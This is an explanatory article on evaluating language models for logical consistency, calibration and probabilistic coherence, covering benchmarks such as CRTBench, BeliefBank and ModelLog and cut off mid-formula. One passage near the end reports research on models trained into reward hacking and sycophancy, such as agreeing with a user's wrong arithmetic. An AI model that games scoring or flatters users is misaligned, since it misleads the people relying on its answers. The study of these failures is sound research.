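# Evaluating logical consistency, calibration and causal reasoning in language models

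## What a consistency, calibration or causal test asks of a language model

Evaluators usually put many questions to a large language model and count the correct answers. Consistency, calibration and causal tests examine properties that this count leaves out. A logical consistency test checks whether a model's answers to related questions could all be true together. A calibration test checks whether the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. A causal test uses questions about causes and effects, where the correct answer can change when a question moves from observing something to bringing it about. For example, a falling barometer is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one.

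### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text it receives, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities for the next token:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ / T)

In the formula, lᵢ is the score, or logit, of token i, and T is the temperature, a number that the user or operator chooses. If "yes" has a logit of 2, "no" has a logit of 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability, then "yes" has probability 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Teaching material from Stanford University gives the example of a model answering who wrote *The Origin of Species*. After "Charles", the most probable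 next token is "Darwin".

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most probable token. The largest cause, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), is that a server processes several users' requests in one batch. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, and rounded sums depend on that order. A tiny difference in a sum can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the program takes. Every test therefore has to account for repeat variation, which is how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question again.

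Models also come in versions that answer in different ways. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents in full one family from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers first train a base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then in two shorter stages. A base model only continues text, so a tester has to word a question to make the answer the natural continuation. In post-training, the developers train the base model on example responses, then on pairs of better and worse responses, and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that pass a check. The results include an "Instruct" model, which gives short, direct answers, and a "Think" model, a type now usually called a reasoning model, which writes a chain of thought (a stretch of reasoning text) before its answer.

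For a reasoning model, the probability of answer a to question x runs through all the chains of thought c that the model might write:

P(a | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(a | x, c), summed over c

A tester who reads the token probabilities after a single chain gets only the last factor. To estimate the left-hand side, the tester has to sample many chains and count the answers. Whether a chain reflects what actually produced the answer is a separate question, called faithfulness. The prompt and the procedure for obtaining an answer or a probability are together called the elicitation, and results can depend heavily on it.

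### Grading answers by how they fit together

Suppose a model answers three questions on three different days. It says that a tomato is a fruit, that a tomato is a vegetable, and that nothing can be both a fruit and a vegetable. Each answer is plausible, and any two of them could be true together, but at least one of the three must be false.

An ordinary benchmark would probably not detect this inconsistency. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes the usual practice as evaluating triplets of input, output and reference answer, while ignoring how one output relates to another. Comparing the three tomato answers with each other shows, without any reference answers, that at least one is wrong, although it can't show which.

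The first answer may use the botanist's sense of "fruit" and the third the cook's, in which case the model has not contradicted itself. A well-made test has to rule this out. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026), which tested whether a model's probabilities for related statements fit together, put the same paragraph of definitions into every question. A question and its reformulations form a question family only if their terms keep the same meanings, because only then does logic determine what the correct answers must be.

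Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give tests of this sort a general form. If the prompts x₁, …, xₙ stand in some relation R, then the answers y₁, …, yₙ must stand in a relation S, and a function scores whether they do:

φ = 1[R(x₁, …, xₙ) → S(y₁, …, yₙ)] − 1

The bracket equals 1 if the "if–then" statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. So φ is −1 when the prompts stand in relation R and the answers violate S, and 0 otherwise. Only the choice of R and S changes from test to test.

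| Test | R: how the prompts are related | S: how the answers must be related |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | They ask the same thing in different words | Same meaning |
| User's opinion | They ask the same thing, but the user reveals a different opinion in each | Same meaning |
| Negation | One statement is the exact negation of the other | One true, the other false |
| Tomato questions | Two place a thing in two classes, the third asks whether the classes can overlap | Any combination except yes, yes, no |

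A failure in the second row is sycophancy, the tendency of an answer to shift towards what the user seems to believe. In the third row, S can require opposite answers only where one statement is the plain negation of the other. Pres and colleagues write their rule for contradictory statements in general. Their example is a model that has newly learned that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, and should now answer "false" to the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. But two contradictory statements can both be false, as "the shirt is red" and "the shirt is blue" are of a green shirt. For pairs like that, S can only rule out answering "true" to both.

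Because a model's answers are random draws, a tester estimates an average of φ, and repeat variation directly affects that average. Suppose a model answers "yes" to one wording with probability 0.9 and to a paraphrase with probability 0.8. Two independent answers, one to each wording, disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the average score is −0.26. Most of this disagreement is repeat variation. Two answers to the first wording differ with probability 0.18, and two answers to the second differ with probability 0.32, which is 0.25 on average. The change of wording accounts for only the remaining 0.01, the square of the difference between 0.9 and 0.8.

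A good score can also be easy to get. A model that answers "yes" to everything passes the first two tests in the table without error but fails every negation pair. Pres and colleagues, who propose φ mainly for training models, concede that a model could learn to avoid contradiction by giving overcautious answers. It makes little sense to interpret a consistency score without also measuring accuracy.

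Calibration fits the general scheme only if the tester also has the true answers. Let q be the model's stated probability that it will answer a certain question correctly. The tester samples N answers to that question and sets aᵢ to 1 if answer i is right and to 0 if it is wrong. Pres and colleagues then score q against the average of the aᵢ. If a model states 0.9 and six of ten sampled answers are right, 0.9 is compared with 0.6. Comparing the sampled answers with one another can't determine the aᵢ, since ten identical answers may all be wrong.

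Confirming that a model is calibrated requires labels, which record what actually happened, but miscalibration can sometimes be shown without them. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves that if a model's probabilities for several related events are all calibrated, then their averages over many cases must be logically consistent. Suppose a model's probabilities for "the customer wants a refund" average 0.6, and its probabilities for "the customer does not want a refund" also average 0.6. The two averages should sum to 1, so at least one of the two series is miscalibrated, whatever the customers wanted. If the averages are consistent, the probabilities may still be miscalibrated.

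### Four properties that can come apart

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A model with perfect accuracy is also logically consistent, because true statements can't contradict one another, but a less accurate model can contradict itself. If a model judges 100 statements and their negations, and makes ten errors in its 200 answers, each in a different pair, it is 95 percent accurate and contradicts itself on 10 percent of the pairs.

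Being consistent without being accurate is even easier. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021) had models complete pairs of sentences such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". A model that fills in ABC both times is consistent but wrong, since the network was NBC.

A set of stated probabilities is probabilistically coherent if at least one probability distribution fits all of them. Someone who bets at incoherent probabilities can be made to lose whatever happens, by a set of bets known as a Dutch book. Coherence does not guarantee that the probabilities match the world. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, imagine a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150 percent. This forecaster is perfectly coherent but neither accurate nor calibrated.

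A model can be calibrated without being coherent, as a simple example from Kato shows. Suppose an event A happens in half of all cases. A model gives A probability 1 whenever it happens and 0 whenever it doesn't, but always gives "not A" probability ½. Both sets of probabilities are calibrated: A always happens when its probability is 1 and never when it is 0, and "not A" happens half the time. Yet in each case the two probabilities add up to 1.5 or 0.5 instead of 1. Calibration averages over cases, so a model can be calibrated even when its probabilities conflict in every one. Li and colleagues describe a practical version, in which a system gives a probability of 0.7 when asked whether a claim has support and 0.6 when asked whether the same claim lacks support. An automated pipeline's action then depends on how the question was phrased.

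Calibration doesn't require much accuracy either. A model that guesses at random among four options and states 25 percent confidence each time is calibrated, because it is right about 25 percent of the time.

Logical consistency and coherence are different properties, and a model can have either without the other, even when every probability above one half is read as "yes" and the rest as "no". Probabilities of 0.7 for a statement and 0.4 for its negation become "yes" and "no", which is consistent, but the probabilities are incoherent because they add up to 1.1. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three labels, exactly one of which applies, are coherent, but they become three answers of "no", which can't all be true. Philosophers know this second case as a form of the lottery paradox. A model can therefore fail a yes-or-no test because of the cut-off, even when its probabilities are coherent.

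Results on different measures also do not always improve together. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones under particular logical constraints, but warned against concluding that larger models reason worse overall.

### Answers and beliefs

A language model that answers "no" to both a statement and its negation is harder to interpret than a person who does the same, whom we would call confused or inattentive. Li and colleagues tested one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, using two methods. When they read the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no" directly, the model rejected both statements in 196 pairs. When they had it write its probabilities out as numbers, it rejected both in only 10 pairs and accepted both in 47. The weights and questions were the same,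 but the errors leaned in opposite directions. If either method reveals what the model believes, we can't tell which from these data.

These tests examine a model's text or token probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar accordingly call coherence a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. Others doubt that models have beliefs at all. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a simple question-answering system built on a language model generates likely continuations of text and has no beliefs in the proper sense. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that a model's internal states represent the world but argues that this is not enough to make them beliefs, because even in minds that have beliefs, not every representation is one. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), Keeling and Street find it plausible that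 models have degrees of confidence, though the evidence is so far inconclusive. Even if models do, they argue, experimental techniques may not track them, in which case the figures researchers report as a model's confidence would generally be false.

Consistency is also hard to use as evidence about a model's beliefs, because some accounts make it part of what a belief is. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) lists some kind of logical consistency among the characteristics of an entity with beliefs. On that view, a contradiction could mean either that the model holds conflicting beliefs or that it has no belief on the matter, and the test result is the same in both cases.

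To get from answers to beliefs one needs a further assumption, namely that a single underlying state lies behind a model's various answers about the same thing. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this assumption into something that can fail. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they elicited 16 outputs, among them a stated probability, a verdict on a rating scale, plain decisions and bets at various odds. They then supposed that one number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, produces all sixteen, and that for a yes-or-no decision j

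logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). The restriction does the real work. If the link between z and the outputs could take any shape whatever, a single real number could encode arbitrary behaviour and the hypothesis would be empty. As it stands, a higher z must always make "yes" more likely.

Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance; for weak models they did much worse. In the best models, the stated probability alone accounted for more than 90 percent of that predictive power, which answers part of Keeling and Street's worry, at least for this kind of task. Weaker models' decisions still rose and fell with z, but the point at which they switched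 to "yes" moved when the same choice was presented as a bet instead of a probability threshold. So a model can have something that works like a belief and still give inconsistent answers.

This is evidence for "belief" in a modest sense. The sixteen outputs all concern one unknown per case, so their predictability doesn't show whether a model's state about one event fits its state about a logically related one, which a consistency test would check. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that any of it amounts to believing. It also isn't quite clear whose belief it would be. When they had two models reason before stating a probability, and repeated the second step several times for each reasoning text, about half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on the reasoning text. The state that predicts the answers therefore belongs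 partly to the trained network and partly to the text it has just written.

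## Testing whether yes-or-no answers contradict one another

To catch a model contradicting itself, a tester needs questions whose correct answers depend on one another. The usual method starts with a base question that has an undisputed answer, such as "Are cats mammals?", and applies a logical operation to it, such as negation. A model that answers "yes" to the base question must answer "no" to "Is it false that cats are mammals?" to be consistent. The tester asks each question in a separate conversation, so the model can't copy its earlier answer, and then checks whether the answers contradict one another.

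The table lists the common operations. In the formulas, ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", → "if … then", ∀x "for every x" and ∃x "for at least one x". The sign ⇔ joins statements that are always true or false together.

| Operation | Formula | Example | Required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P true ⇔ ¬P false | Is the ground wet? / Is it false that the ground is wet? | Opposite |
| Double negation | ¬¬P ⇔ P | Is the ground wet? / Is it false that the ground isn't wet? | Same |
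| Contraposition | (P → Q) ⇔ (¬Q → ¬P) | If it rains, is the ground always wet? / If the ground is dry, is it never raining? | Same |
| De Morgan | ¬(P ∧ Q) ⇔ (¬P ∨ ¬Q) | Is it false that Ann and Ben both came? / Did at least one of them stay away? | Same |
| Quantifier rewriting | ¬∀x F(x) ⇔ ∃x ¬F(x) | Is it false that every swan is white? / Is there a swan that isn't white? | Same |
| Symmetry | R(a, b) ⇔ R(b, a) | Is Ann Ben's cousin? / Is Ben Ann's cousin? | Same |
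| Transitivity | R(a, b) ∧ R(b, c) → R(a, c) | Is Ann older than Ben? / Ben than Cem? / Ann than Cem? | Not yes, yes, no |
| Implication | P → Q | Is a poodle a dog? / Is a poodle an animal? | Not yes, no |
| Mutual exclusion | ¬(P ∧ Q) | Is a swallow a bird? / Is a swallow a fish? | Not yes, yes |

The answer to a statement determines the only consistent answer to its negation. Implication is less restrictive. If a model denies that a poodle is a dog, it can consistently answer yes or no when asked whether a poodle is an animal. Rules about particular relations also need checking before use, since "cousin of" is symmetric but "older than" isn't.

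The simplest rule to test is that a statement implies itself. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, de Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of identical mathematical sentences and asked whether one followed from the other. They counted 3 failures in 2,312 pairs. One model labelled a pair "neutral", explaining that there was no inference between the two sentences because they were the same. In a less trivial test, GPT-4 wrote sentences that were supposed to neither follow from a given sentence nor contradict it. When it later judged its own pairs, it decided that 41.4 percent of these sentences did follow.

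### Paraphrases, constraints and reversed facts

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* tested models on paraphrases, using 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as a person's place of birth. A model filled in the same blank in several wordings of each fact, and its score was the share of pairs of wordings that received the same answer. If a model answers NBC to four wordings and ABC to a fifth, 6 of the 10 pairs agree and it scores 60 percent. Under a stricter rule that requires all five answers to agree, it would score zero.

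BERT-large, a model from 2018, gave the same answer to both wordings in 61.1 percent of pairs. It was right 48.1 percent of the time on one standard wording, and it was right on every wording of a fact 29.5 percent of the time. Its consistency was 65.2 percent on facts it got right in at least one wording and 48.1 percent on facts it never got right, so some apparent contradictions come from guessing.

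Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, extended testing from paraphrases to rules that connect different facts. They collected 2,612 rules about animals and plants, including "if X is a dog, then X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, then X is not a fish". Their measure of inconsistency is

τ = (rules whose condition the model accepts and whose conclusion it rejects) / (rules whose condition the model accepts)

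If a model accepts that a swallow is a bird but rejects one of the four conclusions that the rules draw from that fact, then τ = 0.25. Because the denominator counts only rules whose condition the model accepts, a model that answers "no" to everything can't break a rule.

BeliefBank also tried to repair contradictions. Its system stored a model's answers and passed them to a constraint solver, a program that reverses answers where this lowers the total penalty for broken rules and reversed answers. Suppose the model is 0.9 confident that a poodle is a dog and 0.6 confident that it has no tail, and the rule that dogs have tails has weight 0.8. Keeping both answers breaks the rule, for a penalty of 0.8. Reversing "dog" carries a penalty of 0.9 and reversing "no tail" a penalty of 0.6, so the solver reverses "no tail". (The real system rescales the confidences first.) The system also added earlier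 answers to new questions. The model answered "yes" when asked whether a swallow has gills, but "no" when the question included its earlier answer that a swallow isn't a fish. Kassner and colleagues found that the whole system became more consistent and more accurate.

In the same period, researchers began studying facts that models know in only one direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, reported that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team invented celebrities and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description first, a trained model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes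 this partly to left-to-right training, in which a sentence of the form "A is B" teaches a model to predict B after A but does not directly teach it to predict A after B.

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that more data doesn't solve the problem, because many facts are rare even in trillions of tokens. When they also trained models on reversed text, keeping names intact, the models did much better on reversed questions. The training objective also matters. On one reversal task, *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) measured about 80 percent accuracy for GLM, which is trained to fill in gaps, and 0 percent for Llama, which is trained to predict the next token.

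A model with the reversal curse gives one answer and lacks the other, which isn't strictly a contradiction, and a yes-or-no test might never reveal it. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined the internal representations of models whose training had removed the problem. They found little sign that these models stored each fact once and could read it in both directions, and the evidence better fitted two separate entries. A model can therefore pass a consistency test because it learned each answer separately.

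### CRTBench

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark, CRTBench, to find out which logical operations cause contradictions. It has 350 question families, 50 in each of seven categories: propositional logic, syllogisms, De Morgan's laws, quantifiers, multi-step inference, nested negation, and fallacies about conditionals. Each family has a base question and four reformulations, which makes 1,750 questions in total. The instructions allow the answers "Yes", "No" and "Cannot be determined". Negating a question swaps "Yes" and "No" but leaves "Cannot be determined" unchanged.

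Gu and Chen ran the tests in April 2026. A family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five questions correctly. In the table, "high" means they set the model's reasoning effort to high; without this setting, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini answered without extra reasoning. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Base accuracy | Consistent families | Contraposition | Double negation | Negation | Passive voice |
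|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (high) | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

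GPT-5.4-mini answers almost every base question correctly but passes only three in five families. Contraposition lowers its performance a lot, while a change to the passive voice, included as a rewording without logical content, hardly affects it. The reasoning model o4-mini has little trouble with any of these operations. Prompting GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini to think step by step made almost no difference. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 60.3 to 61.7 percent, and GPT-5.4 did not change.

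High reasoning effort changes which families GPT-5.4 gets right but not the total, which is 303 in both settings. The share of families it gets right rises from 50 to 94 percent on nested negation and falls from 92 to 20 percent on quantifiers. At high effort, it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and the answer key marks all 119 wrong. Its other 131 answers were all correct.

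In at least 35 of the 40 failed families, GPT-5.4 was inconsistent, not just overly cautious. A model that answered "Cannot be determined" five times in a family would be wrong but consistent. Of the 119 "Cannot be determined" answers in the published counts, 38 came on double negations, 26 on quantifier rewrites, 26 on negations and 24 on base questions, which leaves five for the remaining reformulation. At most five failed families can therefore consist entirely of that answer. In the others, GPT-5.4 answered correctly in one wording and "Cannot be determined" in another.

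### What the family score measures

The family score mixes accuracy with consistency because a family counts only if all five answers are correct. Since the base question is one of the five, the score cannot exceed base accuracy, and some gap between the two columns is almost inevitable. If a model gets each answer right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five right in 0.97⁵, or about 86 percent, of families, even if the wording has no effect.

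Without extra reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered 98 percent of the quantifier questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all five questions right in about 90 percent of families (0.98⁵), and it did so in 92 percent. Its inconsistency is therefore no more than a few scattered mistakes would produce. Scattered mistakes don't explain GPT-5.4-mini's 60.3 percent, because that model fails on contraposition much more often than on the passive voice.

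To score consistency alone, one would translate each answer back into an answer to the base question and check whether the five translations match. A model that consistently answered as if cats were not mammals could then pass the cat family. The table's percentages for single operations seem to be calculated this way, although Gu and Chen define them as the share of families in which the model got both the base question and the reformulation right. That definition can't fit the numbers, because negation applies to every family and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 96.9 percent on it with only 95.1 percent of base questions right. The percentages also can't be the share of correct reformulations alone, because GPT-5.4 at high effort got 38 double negations wrong among the quantifier families, while its double-negation score of 95.4 percent allows only 16 failures in all 350 families. Both results are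 possible if the percentages measure how often the two answers agree, whether right or wrong.

Some of the questions are also too unclear for a logic test. Gu and Chen reviewed all the families by hand but didn't measure whether independent readers agreed on the answers. In their example about rain, the required answer to one reformulation, "Is the ground not wet?", is "No". Many English speakers would hear this question as a suggestion that the ground is wet, and would say "Yes" to confirm it. The passive version, "Is the ground made wet?", is about a process, whereas the original was about a state.

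Labels can also be misleading. The base question about cats contains no "if … then", so it has no contrapositive. The question labeled "contrapositive" asks whether a claim that cats are not mammals would be incorrect, which is a double negation. The low score for contraposition may therefore partly measure something other than contraposition. Another family of questions states that a dog must be a mammal and that an animal is a mammal, then asks whether the animal is "necessarily a dog". The correct answer is "no", but a model that overlooks "necessarily" will say that it can't be determined, which would be correct if the question were simply whether the animal is a dog.

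The quantifier category, where the collapse happened, is hard to judge because Gu and Chen print no example from it. They describe the failures as valid inferences about "all" and "some" that the model treated as undetermined. Such an inference can be valid under one convention and invalid under another. For example, "all A are B" implies "some A are B" in Aristotle's logic but not in modern logic, which allows for there being no A. If any items depend on that inference, a model that reasons longer could reasonably treat them as undetermined.

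### Counting contradictions in an ordering

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* describes a test for sets of questions larger than a family with one base question, such as questions about the birth dates of 20 people. The tester asks the model about every pair in both directions ("Was A born before B?", "Was B born before A?") and draws each answer as an arrow from the earlier person to the later one. If the answers are consistent, the people can be arranged in a line with every arrow pointing forwards. A loop, such as A before B, B before C and C before A, shows that the answers contradict one another.

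The inconsistency score is based on the number of arrows that point backwards in the best available line:

I = (arrows pointing backwards) / (N(N − 1) / 2)

where N is the number of items. The denominator is half the number of answers, because a line with more than half its arrows pointing backwards would improve if one simply turned it round. Take four people and twelve answers. If everything fits the order A, B, C, D except that the model twice places D before A, two arrows point backwards and the score is 2/6, or 33 percent. If it makes this mistake in only one of the two directions, the score is 1/6.

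Finding the best line is computationally hard for large N, so the published scores use an approximation and may overstate the inconsistency. A second method, which assigns each item a position and adjusts the positions step by step, gave closely correlated scores (r = 0.98), but a few were above 100 percent, which would be impossible with the best line.

None of the 12 models was fully consistent across the tasks. GPT-4o's contradiction rate was 1.1 percent for recent figures such as Steve Jobs and 13.7 percent for older ones such as the medieval poet Hugh Primas. The rates for o4-mini were 3.7 and 14.7 percent. As with BERT, contradictions were more common where the model probably knew less. Smaller models had contradiction rates of almost 90 percent on the east–west order of American states. In a family tree with 11 members, DeepSeek-R1's answers made one person both a great-grandfather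 and a grandmother.

The score doesn't depend on whether the answers are true. A model that reversed east and west every time would describe a mirror image of the United States and score zero, because its answers would not contradict one another. When the tester supplies facts that determine the whole order, the formula becomes an ordinary error rate.

### Why some constraints are more informative than others

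*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* introduces ModelLog, a framework for testing any logical rule against a model's token probabilities, and a set of tests called ProbCT. Each statement gets a probability of being true. A rule's score is the total probability of the true/false combinations that satisfy it, calculated as if the statements were independent.

Raw token probabilities need adjusting before use. After "A computer is not an", the word "airplane" makes a true sentence, but one small model assigned it a probability of only 0.0055 because dozens of other words would also fit. ModelLog therefore raises a word's odds according to the number of plausible continuations.

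Some rules are very easy to satisfy. Transitivity involves three statements and so eight combinations of true and false, of which it excludes only one (true, true, false). A model that answers by tossing a coin will comply seven times out of eight. ModelLog measures the informativeness of a rule F in bits:

I(F) = −log₂(satisfying combinations / all combinations)

This gives 0.19 bits for transitivity, 0.42 for an implication (which allows three of four combinations) and 1 for the rule that exactly one of two statements is true. The same calculation applies to a CRTBench family. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", requiring the five answers to agree leaves 2 of 32 combinations, which is 4 bits, and requiring them all to be correct leaves one, which is 5 bits.

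To make rules comparable, ModelLog sets the score for chance to 0 and the score for perfect compliance to 1:

ρ = (P(F) − P₀(F)) / (1 − P₀(F))

Here P(F) is the model's probability of satisfying the rule, and P₀(F) is the probability of satisfying it by tossing coins. Suppose the rule is that "A golden retriever is a dog" implies "A golden retriever is a mammal", and a model assigns probability 0.6 to the first statement and 0.5 to the second. It violates the rule with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so P(F) is 0.7. This is lower than P₀(F), which is 0.75, and ρ is −0.2.

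The tests covered base models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. On negation, where exactly one of a statement and its negation should be true, the models did better than chance in only 16 to 23 percent of cases. On spatial exclusion, where for example Paris cannot be in both France and Germany, the figure was 9 to 32 percent. On implication, the smallest Gemma-3 model beat chance in 79.7 percent of cases and the largest in only 45.2 percent. On average, the small model gave the broader statement a higher probability than the specific one, as it should, while the large model did the reverse. The large model may have learned better how people write, since "dog" is a more natural word than "mammal" after "A golden retriever is a", although both are true.

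The score also penalises uncertainty. If a model gives a statement probability p and its negation 1 − p, as it should, then P(F) is p² + (1 − p)². At p = 0.5 this equals 0.5, which is no better than chance. A low ρ can therefore result from uncertainty as well as from contradiction.

### Subtracting repeat variation

Part of the disagreement between two wordings is repeat variation, which a tester can subtract. Let p₁ be the probability that it answers "yes" to one wording and p₂ the probability for another that requires the same answer. (For a negated question, take the probability of "no".) Then

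[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)] − [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] = (p₁ − p₂)²

The left bracket is the probability that answers to different wordings disagree, and the right bracket is the repeat variation, averaged over the two wordings. Subtracting the right from the left gives the effect of the wording.

The tester doesn't know p₁ and p₂ and has to estimate the bracketed terms from repeated runs. Suppose ten runs of one wording give nine "yes" and one "no", and ten runs of the other give six "yes" and four "no". Between the wordings, 42 of the 100 possible pairs of answers disagree. Within the first wording, 9 of 45 pairs disagree, and within the second, 24 of 45, which averages 37 percent. Subtracting this from 42 percent leaves about 5 percentage points. The calculation needs at least two runs per wording, because a single run gives no pairs to compare within a wording. The estimate for one question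 may be slightly negative, but these errors average out over many questions.

When a score covers a whole family of questions, a simpler control is to ask the base question five times, unchanged, and score the five answers as if they came from a family. If the copies pass 86 percent of the time and the real families pass 60 percent of the time, the reformulations account for the 26-point difference.

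Setting the temperature to 0 isn't a substitute for repeated sampling, because it can hide how weak a model's preference is. If "yes" has a probability of 51 percent and "no" 49, the model will nearly always answer "yes", and a trivial change of wording may turn that into an equally steady "no". Repeating each question then shows almost no variation, so the whole disagreement looks like an effect of wording, although the model had hardly any preference. Gu and Chen used temperature 0 wherever the model allowed it and report no repeated runs. Their margin of error, about 5 points for GPT-5.4-mini, reflects the limited number of families and doesn't measure how much the result would vary between runs of the same test.

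### Consistently wrong, or consistently evasive

A model can pass all these tests and still give poor answers. In the paraphrase test of 2021, a program that always named the most common answer for each relation was 100 percent consistent but only 23 percent accurate. A model that replies "Cannot be determined" to every question also never contradicts itself.

Consistency is necessary for reliability but not sufficient. A model that contradicts itself on 20 percent of pairs of a statement and its negation gets at least 10 percent of its answers wrong. Reporting the share of "Cannot be determined" answers next to the consistency score, as Gu and Chen did for the quantifier questions, helps expose evasion.

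The objection has more force when developers train models for consistency, as Pres and colleagues recommend. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to misbehave and then applied seven methods that push a model to agree with itself. Some of the models had learned reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Others had learned sycophancy and would confirm a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Across all seven methods, reward hacking fell in 63 percent of runs, but sycophancy fell in only 25 percent.

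Africa and Mani suggest that selecting for agreement between answers reduces reward hacking because reward hacking takes many different forms from one answer to the next, whereas sycophancy is much the same every time. In a control experiment, they trained each model on a single answer it had generated for each question, without selecting for agreement. Reward hacking fell about as often and sycophancy barely changed, so the benefit may have little to do with consistency.

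Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind had earlier used consistency training to reduce sycophancy. They trained a model to answer a question containing the user's opinion as it would answer the same question without that opinion. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before this training. An ordinary model usually answers the neutral question without flattery, so the training extends a good answer to more situations. Their own models were already sycophantic and often gave the bad answer to the neutral question too.

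## Testing whether stated probabilities fit together

Two probabilities can conflict slightly or badly, whereas two yes-or-no answers either contradict each other or don't. A test of probabilities therefore needs to measure how large each conflict is, as well as having rules for what counts as one. The table gives the basic rules, using the example of a day when the probability of rain is 0.8, of wind 0.5, and of both 0.4.

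| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(not A) = 1 − P(A) | No rain: 0.2 |
| Addition | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | Rain or wind: 0.9 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | Rain and wind: between 0.3 and 0.5 |
| Conditional probability | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | Wind, given rain: 0.5 |

Probabilities can obey such rules for every pair of events and still be incoherent. Suppose a model gives each of three candidates for one office a 0.5 chance of winning. Any two of these probabilities are consistent with each other, but all three add up to 1.5, and the total can't exceed 1. For this reason, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that passing pairwise checks doesn't establish that a single distribution fits all of a model's probabilities.

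The mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a single condition that covers all the rules. He treated each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and let a bettor buy or sell tickets at those prices. A bettor facing the model with the three candidates can sell it one ticket on each, taking in 1.5 and paying out at most 1. A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. De Finetti's 1937 theorem states that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against it.

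The easy half of the theorem says that coherent probabilities allow no Dutch book. If some distribution fits the prices, then under that distribution every ticket costs exactly what it pays on average. Any combination of bets therefore has an average profit of zero, so it can't make a profit in every outcome. The harder half says that every incoherent set of probabilities allows a Dutch book. This matters to a tester because, as Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*, if a model's answers allow no Dutch book, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent.

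### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the profit that the best Dutch book guarantees. They divide the possible outcomes as finely as the events allow, and set Mᵢⱼ to 1 if event i happens in outcome j and to 0 if it doesn't. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a ticket sold. The measure is

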